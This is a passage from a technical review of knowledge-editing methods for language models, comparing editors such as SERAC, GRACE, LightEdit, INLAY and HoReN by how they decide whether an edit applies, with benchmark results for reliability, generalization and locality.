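AlphaEdit requires its sample of preserved keys before the first edit. Eskandar and colleagues report that collecting this sample for Llama 3 takes roughly 56 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and each new model requires a new sample. Their editor, LOKI, projects onto the null space of $W$ itself. This space always exists because $W$ maps a longer vector to a shorter one, and computing it requires no text. They report up to 14% higher average accuracy for LOKI than for existing methods.

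The theory behind this choice is weaker than AlphaEdit's. Eskandar and colleagues prove that directions unused by the keys during training lie in the null space of $W$. Preserving old outputs would require the reverse, that the keys use no direction in the null space of $W$. A preserved key may have a component that $W$ currently maps to zero, and an edit in that direction would change the key's output.

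### Which layer to edit

ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. In GPT-J the default is layer 6. Meng and colleagues saw the success of their edits as support for this choice, since edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best in the middle layers that tracing had picked out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the link directly and found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit. Datta and colleagues summarize the finding as tracing scores often correlating poorly with editing success across several variants of the editing problem.

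Causal tracing measures whether restoring a hidden state brings back the old answer, whereas an edit needs a layer where a new write can override that answer. Every MLP layer adds to the same running hidden state, so a write can succeed in a layer that played little part in recalling the original fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the fact.

Datta and colleagues propose a replacement for tracing. For each layer $L$ they compare two gradients, one for the old answer $y_i$ to a prompt $x_i$ and one for the new answer $y'_i$:

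$$\text{score}(L) = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(x_i, y_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(x_i, y'_i)$$

Here $\theta_L$ is the weights of layer $L$ and $\ell$ is the loss. The method scores each layer on a small sample of edits, then uses the highest-scoring layer for all edits. This requires no trial edits and was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

Editing one fixed layer is usually enough. Datta and colleagues compared the best single layer with the best layer for each individual fact, on three models and five datasets. In five of the fifteen combinations, reliability did not differ significantly, and most of the other gaps were small. The best layers varied much more between models than between datasets. These results are in tension with LOKI's assumption that a fixed choice holds editors back, which is why it picks layers separately for each fact.

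The gradient method improves on causal tracing by a modest 1.9% on average on a combined score for GPT-2 XL, mainly through higher reliability. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, R-ROME's reliability on that model rose from 68.9% to 74.8%, while locality fell from 56.9% to 55.9%. On some models, the choice of layer hardly affects reliability. For Llama 2 on zsRE, reliability averaged 95.8% with randomly chosen layers and reached 96.3% with the gradient method. A good layer makes edits succeed more often, but these results give little evidence that it makes them more selective.

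### When the covariance term hurts generalization

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that the covariance term does harm when several facts share a subject, such as Apple's chief executive and headquarters. The key comes from the subject's name, so these edits have nearly the same key but need different values. The existing method MEMIT-Merge searches for one value that satisfies all the edits. The edited model then completes the original sentences correctly but often fails when a user asks for the same fact in a question or an instruction.

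Their diagnosis compares two distances. The first is how far a value can move before the model loses the new answer in more than about a tenth of cases. In 200 samples with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this tolerance averaged 92.9 for isolated edits but only 23.3 for joint ones, because a joint value has to serve several facts. The second is how far the edit's output moves when the prompt changes form. This shift averaged 26.1 with the covariance term, which exceeds the tolerance for joint edits, and 17.4 with the identity matrix in place of $C$.

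The two-key example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rewording moves the edited key from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.2)$. The plain address $(1, 0)$ still delivers the full write, but ROME's address $(1, -0.639)$ delivers only 87% of it. The inverse of $C$ amplifies differences in directions that are rare in ordinary text, and rewording can shift the key in those directions as easily as in any other.

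Removing the covariance term should damage locality, since that is what it protects. Liu, Si and colleagues found that it was mostly unnecessary for this purpose. The keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of about 0.04, so they were already close to the orthogonal case. For one subject in different forms of prompt, the similarity was 0.88 to 0.92. Their editor, RoSE, uses the identity matrix and also averages gradients over several phrasings of each fact when it searches for the value. The following results are for instruction-style questions about subjects with several edits:

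| Model and editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

Removing either component lowered both reliability and generalization, so the covariance term accounts for only part of the problem. RoSE also needs all the facts about a subject at once, and Liu, Si and colleagues consider it unsuitable for edits that arrive one at a time. An overlap of 0.04 between subjects is negligible for a single edit but could add up over thousands. Editors that keep a record of old keys have done best on long sequences of edits.

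## SERAC: a separate classifier decides whether an edit applies

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, an editor that keeps edits in a list and uses a separate classifier to decide whether one of them applies. SERAC leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write every edit into shared weights, with no gate. The classifier takes only text as input, unlike the gates in GRACE and later editors, which use the edited model's hidden states.

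### How SERAC answers a query

SERAC stores each edit $z_i$ as a piece of text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a new input $x$ arrives, it goes through these steps:

1. The scope classifier $g$ estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that $x$ is in its scope.
2. SERAC picks the edit $z^*$ with the highest probability.
3. If that probability is below 0.5, the base model answers as if there were no edits.
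4. Otherwise a second, usually smaller network, the counterfactual model $h$, reads $z^*$ and $x$ together and gives the answer. The base model plays no part.

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

SERAC uses a yes-or-no decision and a replacement answer instead of an address and a write. If the classifier correctly rejects an input, the output is exactly what it was before editing. Edits can't damage one another's stored text, and making 75 edits one at a time produces the same editor as making them together. Each edit takes up about 3 kilobytes. Because SERAC needs no access to the base model's weights, the same trained editor worked almost equally well on T5 question-answering models of several sizes.

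The design also has limitations. SERAC retrieves one edit per query, so it cannot combine two edits in one answer. The counterfactual model also answers without the base model, so when a question needs both the edit and other knowledge, that other knowledge must come from the smaller counterfactual model.

### Training and hard negatives

Mitchell and colleagues train the two networks separately on a dataset of example edits, each with inputs inside and outside its scope. The classifier learns to output 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second:

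$$\ell(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log g_\phi(z_e, x_{\text{in}}) + \log\big(1 - g_\phi(z_e, x_{\text{out}})\big)\right]$$

The counterfactual model learns to answer in-scope inputs correctly when given the edit. Its loss is $-\log p_\psi(y_{\text{in}} \mid z_e, x_{\text{in}})$.

Random unrelated questions are easy negatives for a classifier, so the harder test set, QA-hard, uses questions that resemble the edit. An embedding model ranks the other questions by similarity to the edited one, and the negatives come from ranks 51 to 100. Skipping the first 50 avoids including real rewordings. For an edit about the type of the submarine USS Lawrence, one hard negative is about the type of USS Sumner. QA-hard also has harder in-scope inputs whose answers differ from the edited answer, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" or a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May is prime minister.

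### The four tasks and their results

The first two tasks, QA and QA-hard, use zsRE with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. The third updates a fact-checking model with evidence from Wikipedia revisions made in early 2020. In each of these tasks the editors made ten edits at once. The cells below give edit success on in-scope inputs, then locality, in per cent:

| Editor | QA | QA-hard | Fact-checking |
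|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2 / 94.6 | 32.1 / 89.1 | 60.1 / 99.8 |
| MEND | 82.3 / 81.3 | 47.8 / 74.5 | 59.8 / 97.9 |
| SERAC's classifier, with the base model reading the edit | 48.7 / 97.0 | 27.8 / 97.3 | 62.7 / 99.0 |
| SERAC | 98.6 / 99.1 | 91.3 / 97.2 | 87.7 / 94.9 |

The third row uses the same classifier but puts the retrieved edit into the base model's prompt. This method fails on all three tasks, so in 2022 SERAC needed a network trained to follow the edit as well as a good classifier.

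The fourth task, ConvSent, changes the opinions that BlenderBot, a 90-million-parameter chatbot, expresses. Each edit is a description such as "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive", with no question or answer. The chatbot should then express that sentiment when a user asks about the topic and behave as before on the other 15,988 topics in the dataset. The success score multiplies two parts: how much more probable responses with the requested sentiment are than responses with the opposite one, and whether the model stays on topic. An editor with no effect would score around 0.5. MEND scored 0.494 and SERAC 0.991, with no measurable change on other topics. Before the vaccine edit, the chatbot's responses were nearly always against vaccines, and afterwards they were consistently in favour. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a government could require companies to edit chatbots in this way to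 spread propaganda.

SERAC's errors come mostly from the classifier. It recognized only 85.5% of the harder in-scope questions in QA-hard, while the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of them correctly when given the edit. On the fact-checking task, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6% of the hard negatives. This is partly because the default classifier turns each text into a single vector and compares distances, and two sentences that give 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths have nearly the same vector. A slower classifier that reads both texts together cut the share of wrongly changed fact-checking answers from 24.7% to 7.4%.

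These models are very small by current standards, but SERAC still does well against newer editors. In a 2026 comparison on UniEdit, a broad 2025 benchmark, it scored 99.0% on reliability, 85.7% on generalization and 84.3% on locality, ahead of AlphaEdit on the first two.

### Leaving the edit in the prompt

Larger language models follow prompts much better than the base models in SERAC's tests, so putting the edit in the prompt is an option again. Researchers call this in-context editing, or IKE. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) proposes a much shorter replacement for the passage that states the new fact. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to build a prompt that balances the three standard scores.

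*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) goes further and recommends against changing a model's parameters for minor updates. Its alternative, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), keeps the new facts in a text file. A retriever finds the facts most similar to the query, and the language model either returns the one that answers the question or replies "no relevant fact". If it returns a fact, it is prompted again to answer the question using that fact. Otherwise, it answers the question without any added facts.

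The second check is there because similarity doesn't reliably show whether an edit applies to a question. For example, one test edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, and a locality question asks for his mother's name. The question scores high on similarity because it is also about DiCaprio, even though the edit shouldn't change the answer.

He and colleagues compared SCR with ten editors, applying every edit in the dataset in sequence (839 for WikiData-counterfact and 1,301 for zsRE) and letting the model answer freely. An answer counted as correct if the expected text appeared in the first 30 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

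| Dataset | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData-counterfact | AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| WikiData-counterfact | SCR | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |
| zsRE | AlphaEdit | 77.3 | 65.2 | 76.4 | 13.7 |
| zsRE | SCR | 78.9 | 66.6 | 98.7 | 41.3 |

Only GRACE was more reliable, but it almost never generalized. ROME and MEND scored close to zero on every measure. Two months later, He and colleagues published a benchmark that extended the comparison to models trained for step-by-step reasoning, and SCR again performed best in every setting.

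This is good evidence against long sequences of weight edits, but weaker evidence that editing is unnecessary. Like SERAC, SCR has a memory, a scope decision and a model that reads the edit, but the language model does the work of SERAC's two trained networks. SERAC itself was not among the ten editors. With only ten edits, some weight editors were also more reliable than SCR. On WikiData-counterfact with Llama 2, ROME's reliability was 100% and SCR's was 60%, though ROME's locality was 26% and SCR's was 93%. SCR depends heavily on how well the model reads. On the full dataset, its reliability was 52.3% with Llama 2 and 92.4% with Llama 3.1. Even with the right fact in the prompt, the model answered most questions about the fact's consequences incorrectly.

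### LightEdit: selecting the fact and suppressing the old answer

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) returns to a trained classifier but keeps the base model to read the selected facts and answer. Its editor, LightEdit, retrieves the five stored facts closest to the query. A selector built on the language model XLM-RoBERTa reads the query with each fact and keeps those with a relevance probability of at least 0.5. If it keeps none, the unedited model answers. The selector needed only 1,000 training examples.

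A model may have the new fact in its prompt and still prefer the old answer. LightEdit therefore adjusts the score of the first answer token:

$$\log p'(x_1) = \log p(x_1 \mid \text{new facts}, q) - \alpha\, \log p(x_1 \mid s, r)$$

The second term is the model's original prediction for subject $s$ and relation $r$, without the new fact, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Jung and colleagues write this term only for the old answer's first token. But subtracting the same number from every candidate's score would not change their ranking, so the method presumably computes the term for each candidate, as in the contrastive decoding it draws on.

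One of their edits changes the sculptor Antoine Laurent Dantan's nationality from French to German. With invented probabilities, suppose that the model gives "French" 0.5 and "German" 0.4 when the new fact is in the prompt, and 0.9 and 0.01 when it isn't. The adjusted scores are

$$\text{French: } \ln 0.5 - 0.2\ln 0.9 \approx -0.67, \qquad \text{German: } \ln 0.4 - 0.2\ln 0.01 \approx 0.00$$

and "German" wins. The same subtraction favours any token the model used to find unlikely, including absurd ones. This may be why a larger $\alpha$ does harm: at 0.5, reliability on zsRE fell from 95.4% to 86.9%.

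The scores below show reliability, generalization and locality, in per cent, after 1,000 sequential edits to Llama 3.1 8B. RECIPE is an earlier retrieval-based editor that needs much more training. RIPE is a dataset of facts related to each edit.

| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | RIPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 91.4 / 57.3 / 37.9 | 71.4 / 64.1 / 53.3 | 98.3 / 48.2 / 28.6 |
| RECIPE | 92.3 / 91.6 / 97.5 | 88.9 / 80.0 / 61.1 | 56.8 / 50.5 / 56.8 |
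| LightEdit | 95.4 / 94.8 / 99.7 | 99.7 / 81.4 / 97.8 | 98.5 / 96.3 / 99.8 |

LightEdit's selector accounts for nearly all of its locality. Removing the selector lowered locality on zsRE to 46.1%, while removing the suppression step left locality at 99.8% but lowered reliability to 89.8%. IKE, which has no selector, also had low locality with a single zsRE edit, at 65.6%, despite 99.8% reliability. LightEdit's selector was trained on the training data of the same three datasets, which probably helps it there. On UniEdit, which was not used in training, locality was 92.4%, still eight points above SERAC's.

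### Separate adapters for writing and suppressing

*When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) changes how the model handles queries that the gate rejects. Its editor, RRDA, has two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the base model stays frozen. If a router picks one of the stored edits, RRDA adds that edit to the prompt and switches on the edit adapter. If the router picks none, RRDA switches on the locality adapter.

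The edit adapter's training combines ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer with a ranking loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathrm{softplus}\big(m - \text{score}(x, y^+) + \text{score}(x, y^-)\big)$$

where the score is the average log-probability per token, $y^+$ is the new answer, $y^-$ the old one, and $m$ the margin by which the first should win. The locality adapter trains on the same kind of loss with the two answers swapped.

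The ablation for Llama 3.1 8B shows how much each part adds (in per cent):

| Setting | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | zsRE generalization | zsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.3 | 87.9 | 24.9 | 82.0 |
| Edit in prompt, no adapters | 59.4 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 76.0 |
| Full RRDA | 62.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 |

Most of RRDA's generalization comes from the text in the prompt, and its adapters mainly improve locality. Zhang and Huang count a locality prompt as correct when the old or protected answer is more probable than the new one, rather than when the output matches the base model's. This is why RRDA can score higher on locality than the base model itself. Its locality adapter raises the score by changing the model's behaviour on out-of-scope prompts, whereas SERAC leaves those prompts to the unmodified base model.

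Their comparison of routers is more widely useful, and it found no single rule for relevance that worked on both CounterFact and zsRE. On CounterFact, a router based on embedding similarity correctly left alone only 49.0% of the prompts that needed no edit, while a small network trained on word features left alone 98.5%. On zsRE, the embedding router was right on 90.0% of these prompts, but routing by the subject's name failed on all of them because they all named the edited subject. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which edits models that read images as well as text, trains a separate scope classifier for each dataset, using that dataset's own locality examples as negatives. A classifier trained this way may learn which prompts the benchmark treats as out of scope more than which prompts the edit should affect.

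### INLAY: a test in which rejecting an edit never pays

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, August 2026) reports that these benchmarks cannot measure a scope decision. The evidence comes from INLAY, an editor Singh built so that every possible decision could be carried out and scored. INLAY stores each edit as a row with an embedding of the question and the tokens of the answer. A gate checks how similar the query is to the closest stored question, how far that match leads the second closest, and whether the query concerns the same relation. If the gate fires, INLAY raises the score of each stored answer token in turn so that the model outputs it; otherwise, the output is identical to the base model's.

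#### The experiment

The 1,689 test queries came from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE-CF, in the three formats of *AKEW* (2024), a benchmark that supplies each edit as a clean fact (structured), as a passage of prose (unstructured), or as facts extracted from prose. Singh ran every available action on each query: reciting the stored answer, reasoning over the retrieved text, and abstaining, which leaves the question to the unedited model. Singh then compared two ways of choosing among these actions, an oracle and a static policy. The oracle picks whichever action turned out to be right for each query, so no real classifier can beat it. The static policy is one line of code that recites where possible, otherwise reasons over the text, and never abstains.

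The two were equally accurate in all nine combinations (in per cent):

| Dataset | Structured | Unstructured | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 100.0 | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| WikiUpdate | 99.6 | 42.8 | 48.0 |
| MQuAKE-CF | 100.0 | 81.0 | 85.7 |

Abstaining gave the right answer on 19 queries, but another action also gave the right answer on each of them, so a perfect scope classifier would not have added any correct answers.

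The result also overturned Singh's earlier finding that a trained router was better at judging individual queries. INLAY's gates had lowered accuracy on MQuAKE-CF by up to 15.9 points, and raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 made no difference because confidence in the wrong matches was already above 0.97. A trained router that compared the best match with its competitors recovered 15.9 points in two of the combinations. After the oracle test, Singh concluded that the router had only learned to overrule gates that misfired, which the static policy does without training.

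#### Why abstaining could not win

The correct answer to each of the 1,689 queries is the post-edit one, so the unedited model's old answer counts as wrong. To check this explanation, Singh deleted the matching edit from memory for a random half of the queries, which made abstaining the correct choice for them. The oracle's lead over the static policy rose from zero to 4.2 points, and abstaining was the only successful action on 52 queries. Singh acknowledges that the size of this gain is weak evidence about real use because the negatives are artificial.

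The claim that current benchmarks cannot measure the decision at all is too broad. CounterFact and zsRE both contain locality questions, and an editor that never abstained would do badly on them. LightEdit loses more than 50 points without its selector, so a scope classifier can improve scores on existing data. Singh's own tables include locality scores, such as 82.6% for INLAY on CounterFact with GPT-J. The negative result does hold for accuracy measured only on questions about edited facts. A paper that reports only that accuracy gives no evidence that its classifier can reject anything.

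A locality test can be too easy even when it is scored separately. INLAY scored 100% on zsRE's locality questions with GPT-J, and LightEdit's selector also made no errors on zsRE, so the dataset can hardly separate good classifiers from adequate ones. Results also depend on how many edits are stored at once. Singh's main runs cleared the memory before each new edit, so the gate's runner-up check had nothing to compare. In a separate test with 400 edits held at once in GPT-2 XL, turning that check on raised locality from 56.7% to 100%.

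RippleEdits, a benchmark that includes questions about other facts about the edited subject, is harder for INLAY. On GPT-J, INLAY scored 5.1% on preserving those facts, compared with 17.0% for the unedited model and 27.6% for plain retrieval into the prompt. The relation check should have stopped INLAY from applying edits to these questions, but a bug had left it switched off. Fixing the bug raised the overall RippleEdits score only from 22.5% to 22.8%. In a separate test, the check reduced the share of questions to which the gate wrongly applied an edit from 96.7% to 66.7%.

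## GRACE: stored hidden states with a distance threshold

SERAC's classifier must be trained on a dataset of example edits before it can be used. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) proposed an editor that needs no such training, only the edits themselves. GRACE saves the hidden state that each edited prompt produces. When a new prompt produces a hidden state close enough to a saved one, GRACE applies the corresponding edit. The model's weights do not change.

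### The codebook and the lookup

GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry in the codebook has three parts:

- The key $k_i$ is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model read the edited prompt.
- The value $v_i$ is a vector that can replace the layer's output.
- The radius $\epsilon_i$ is the distance from the key within which another hidden state counts as a match.

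For a new prompt with hidden state $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key, $k_{i^*}$, by ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The layer's output is then

$$h^{(l)} = \begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } \|h - k_{i^*}\| < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ f^{(l)}(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f^{(l)}$ is the unedited layer. The address of an edit is therefore a ball around its key. ROME's address gives every prompt some share of the write, but here a prompt receives either the whole value or nothing.

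In GPT-style models, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt. It finds the replacement by starting from a random vector and taking 100 steps of gradient descent towards the new answer.

### Three cases when an edit arrives

Let $d$ be the distance from the new edit's hidden state to the nearest key $k_i$, and let $\epsilon_0$ be the starting radius, which the operator chooses. GRACE then does one of three things:

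1. **Add.** If the codebook is empty or $d > \epsilon_i + \epsilon_0$, the new ball would not overlap the nearest one. GRACE trains a value and adds an entry with radius $\epsilon_0$.
2. **Expand.** If the balls would overlap and both edits have the same answer, GRACE keeps the existing entry and enlarges its radius to $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_0$, which is enough to reach the new hidden state.
3. **Split.** If the balls would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to $d/2$, so that the two balls only touch.

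### A worked example with three prompts

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, give three prompts that show how this can go wrong. Here they have invented positions in a plane:

- The edit, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", at $(0, 0)$.
- A rewording, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", at $(0, 1.1)$.
- A different fact, "The twin city of Portsmouth is", at $(0.8, 0)$.

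Suppose the starting radius is 1 and the operator makes three edits in a row:

| Edit | Case | Radius afterwards | Rewording | Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Add | 1 | Missed, since 1.1 > 1 | Wrongly matched, since 0.8 < 1 |
| The rewording, with the same answer | Expand, since 1.1 < 1 + 1 | 2 | Correct | Wrongly matched |
| Portsmouth, with a different answer | Split, since 0.8 < 2 + 1 | 0.4 for each key | Missed again | Correct |

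After the first edit, the rewording falls just outside the radius and keeps its old answer, while Portsmouth gets Pittsburgh's answer. No other radius would fix this, because any radius large enough to include the rewording also includes Portsmouth. The third edit then undoes the second, because the rewording never had its own key.

Such losses are common in practice. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues tested MELO, a later editor that manages its codebook the same way. After 300 edits, each needing several wordings, the codebook had 1,554 entries and MELO had forgotten 301.

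### The original tasks and results

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on real errors by three models that are small by current standards. A 60-million-parameter T5 model answered zsRE questions. A BERT classifier, trained on older cases sorted under different rules, sorted US Supreme Court documents into 11 topics. GPT-2 XL received 1,392 edits that replaced false sentences in machine-written biographies with sentences from Wikipedia.

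Each cell below gives the score on the model's original test data, then the score on the edits, both after the full sequence of edits. The first task uses F1 (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) and the second uses accuracy, both in per cent. The third uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Editor | Questions | Court cases | Biographies |
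|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 / 31 | 99 / 55 | 16.0 / 132.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 56 / 82 | 52 / 52 | 1,449 / 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning, with regular retraining on past edits | 27 / 99 | 67 / 83 | 2,394 / 35.3 |
| MEND | 25 / 27 | 19 / 27 | 1,370 / 1,755 |
| Defer, a simplified SERAC | 72 / 31 | 33 / 41 | 8,184 / 133.3 |
| GRACE | 69 / 96 | 81 / 82 | 15.8 / 7.1 |

GRACE had the best balance on all three tasks. It needed only 137 keys for 1,000 zsRE edits, because many edits had the same answer and similar hidden states. It needed 1,341 keys for the biographies, since almost every edit had its own answer. On court cases, accuracy on the original data fell from 99% to 81% even though the weights had not changed. Presumably some balls contained older cases that the classifier had been getting right.

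GRACE also generalized to held-out rewordings in these tests. Its score on them rose steadily over 3,000 edits to T5, and the middle layers did better than the first and last ones. But the edits included other rewordings of the same questions, so GRACE could widen its radii to suit them. It would not have those extra rewordings if an operator entered each correction only once.

### Why GRACE misses rewordings

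With larger GPT-style models and one prompt per edit, GRACE's generalization nearly disappears. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used GRACE to edit Llama 2 with zsRE facts. Locality was 100% throughout and reliability was still 93% after 1,000 edits, but generalization fell from 36% after one edit to 16% after ten and 8% after 1,000. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues measured 0.2% generalization on CounterFact. He and colleagues saw the same pattern when they let edited models answer freely, as did Li, Xu and Xu (2026), who used GRACE as a baseline in *ALOE*.

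One cause of GRACE's low generalization is that the radii shrink. Wang and colleagues followed 15 consecutive edits and found that radii decayed exponentially as new edits conflicted with old ones. Starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all led to low generalization and high locality. The starting value matters little because the first split replaces it with half the distance to a neighbour. Shrinking can't be the only cause, though, since generalization was already low after a single edit, before any split.

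#### Shared words and shared meaning

The distance between hidden states reflects wording as well as meaning. For CounterFact edits, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues compared the edit's distance to a rewording with its distance to a similarly worded prompt about another subject. In the second layer, the prompt about the other subject was closer in 46% of cases for T5-small, 10% for GPT-2 XL and 11% for Llama 2. The proportion rose again in the middle layers. When the other prompt is closer, no radius can include the rewording and exclude that prompt.

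Newer models have this problem too. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Shared words distorted similarity at every depth, even after they scaled all hidden states to the same length. Instruction tuning helped only in the later layers. On CounterFact, the last token's hidden state also did worse than an average over all tokens, which is a disadvantage for GRACE. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports a similar weakness in locate-then-edit methods, whose keys it calls "both sensitive and unspecific".

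For Llama 2, though, the rewording was closer in about nine cases out of ten, so wording alone doesn't explain a generalization score of 0.2%. GRACE also can't determine the right radius from a single edited prompt, because that prompt doesn't show how far away its rewordings lie, and later conflicts only shrink the radius.

#### Learning a better distance

Hidden states contain the information needed to decide whether an edit applies to an input, but raw distance is a poor way to extract it. PENME, an editor by Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, passes each hidden state through a small trained network before measuring distance. Training moves rewordings closer to their edit and other facts farther away. PENME then sets each edit's radius to the distance to its farthest training rewording, plus a margin.

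With 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2, PENME reached 90.6% generalization and 86.9% locality. These scores measure whether it retrieved the right entry, not what the model then wrote. PENME loses GRACE's main convenience because its network must be trained on rewordings and unrelated prompts. A network trained on a different set of 2,000 edits reached 81.8% generalization on new ones, so one network can serve later edits with some loss of accuracy.

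### HoReN: comparing directions

Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, keep GRACE's codebook but replace the radius with a different retrieval rule. HoReN averages the hidden states of roughly the last 60% of the prompt's tokens and scales the result to length 1. It treats every key in the same way. For vectors $q$ and $k$ of length 1,

$$\|q - k\|^2 = 2 - 2\,q \cdot k$$

so distance depends only on the angle between them. Two hidden states that point in the same direction now match even if one is much longer. Fang, Xie and Ran argue that length mostly reflects how strongly a particular prompt activates the layer, and that direction identifies the fact.

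#### The retrieval rule

Before looking for a match, HoReN moves the query slightly towards the stored keys. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, models of memory in which a noisy pattern moves step by step towards a stored one. With the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$, the steps are:

1. Compare the query with every key and turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, qK^\top)$, with $\beta = 20$.
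2. Take the weighted average of the keys and scale it to length 1: $\hat q = pK / \|pK\|$.
3. Move the query a tenth of the way towards that average and rescale it: $q' \propto 0.9\,q + 0.1\,\hat q$.
4. Find the key with the largest inner product $q' \cdot k_i$. If this exceeds a threshold $c$, add that key's value to the layer's output at the last prompt token. Otherwise, leave the output alone.

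Suppose a rewording has a similarity of 0.83 with its own key and 0.3 with each of 1,000 others. Its own key gets about 98% of the weight, because $\beta$ magnifies differences in similarity. The move raises the similarity from 0.83 to about 0.86, just above the 0.85 threshold for Llama 3.1. An unrelated query whose similarity to every key is 0.3 can turn by at most about 6 degrees, so its similarity stays far below the threshold.

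HoReN also handles conflicts differently. If a new edit matches an existing key but has a different answer, HoReN adds an entry and leaves the old one unchanged. All entries use the same threshold, so no threshold shrinks. If the answers agree, HoReN trains the existing value further on the new prompt. It always stores the original query as the key, because storing the shifted version would gradually pull the keys together.

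#### What each part contributes

Fang, Xie and Ran compared four versions after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B (all figures in per cent):

| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, with averaged hidden states | 100 | 7 | 100 |
| GRACE, with averaged hidden states of length 1 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| HoReN without scaling to length 1 | 96 | 75 | 7 |
| HoReN | 99 | 93 | 99 |

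In the first row, averaging over many tokens still left generalization at 7%, which suggests that GRACE's reliance on the last token is not its main weakness. Scaling raised generalization to 33%, and Fang, Xie and Ran attribute the rest of the gain to the Hopfield step.

That effect is surprisingly large for such a small movement. With a threshold of 0.85, moving a rewording towards a single key makes a difference only if their similarity is already between about 0.82 and 0.85. Either most rewordings fall in this narrow range, or the versions differed in some other way. One possible difference is GRACE's shrinking radii, if the scaled version still used them.

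More update steps would reduce locality. Fang, Xie and Ran prove that repeating the standard Hopfield update indefinitely takes every query to a fixed point among the weighted averages of the keys, even if the query is unrelated to any edit. In their tests, locality fell from about 95% with two steps to 60% with four and 7% with eight.

#### Up to 50,000 edits

The main comparison used zsRE and Llama 3.1 8B. The edited model generated its own answer tokens, but only as many as the expected answer had, and the score is the share that matched. WISE, another editor in the table, stores its edits in a second copy of one layer. The cells show reliability, generalization and locality, in per cent:

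| Editor | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99 / 5 / 100 | 99 / 6 / 100 |
| WISE | 62 / 59 / 99 | 37 / 36 / 98 |
| AlphaEdit | 97 / 92 / 74 | 21 / 17 / 2 |
| UltraEdit | 88 / 86 / 54 | 86 / 84 / 42 |
| HoReN | 99 / 93 / 99 | 99 / 92 / 96 |

After 50,000 sequential edits, HoReN still had reliability above 99%, generalization above 91% and locality of 89%. It also did well on models from other families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, where generalization was 66% after 10,000 edits. That model splits its MLP layers into many specialized sub-networks, so Fang, Xie and Ran attached the codebook to an attention layer instead.

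The comparison may understate what GRACE can do. Both codebooks were at layer 29 of 32, and Hartvigsen and colleagues had found that late layers generalized worse in T5. GRACE also used the same starting radius of 1 for every model, while HoReN's threshold varied from 0.55 to 0.85 to suit each one.

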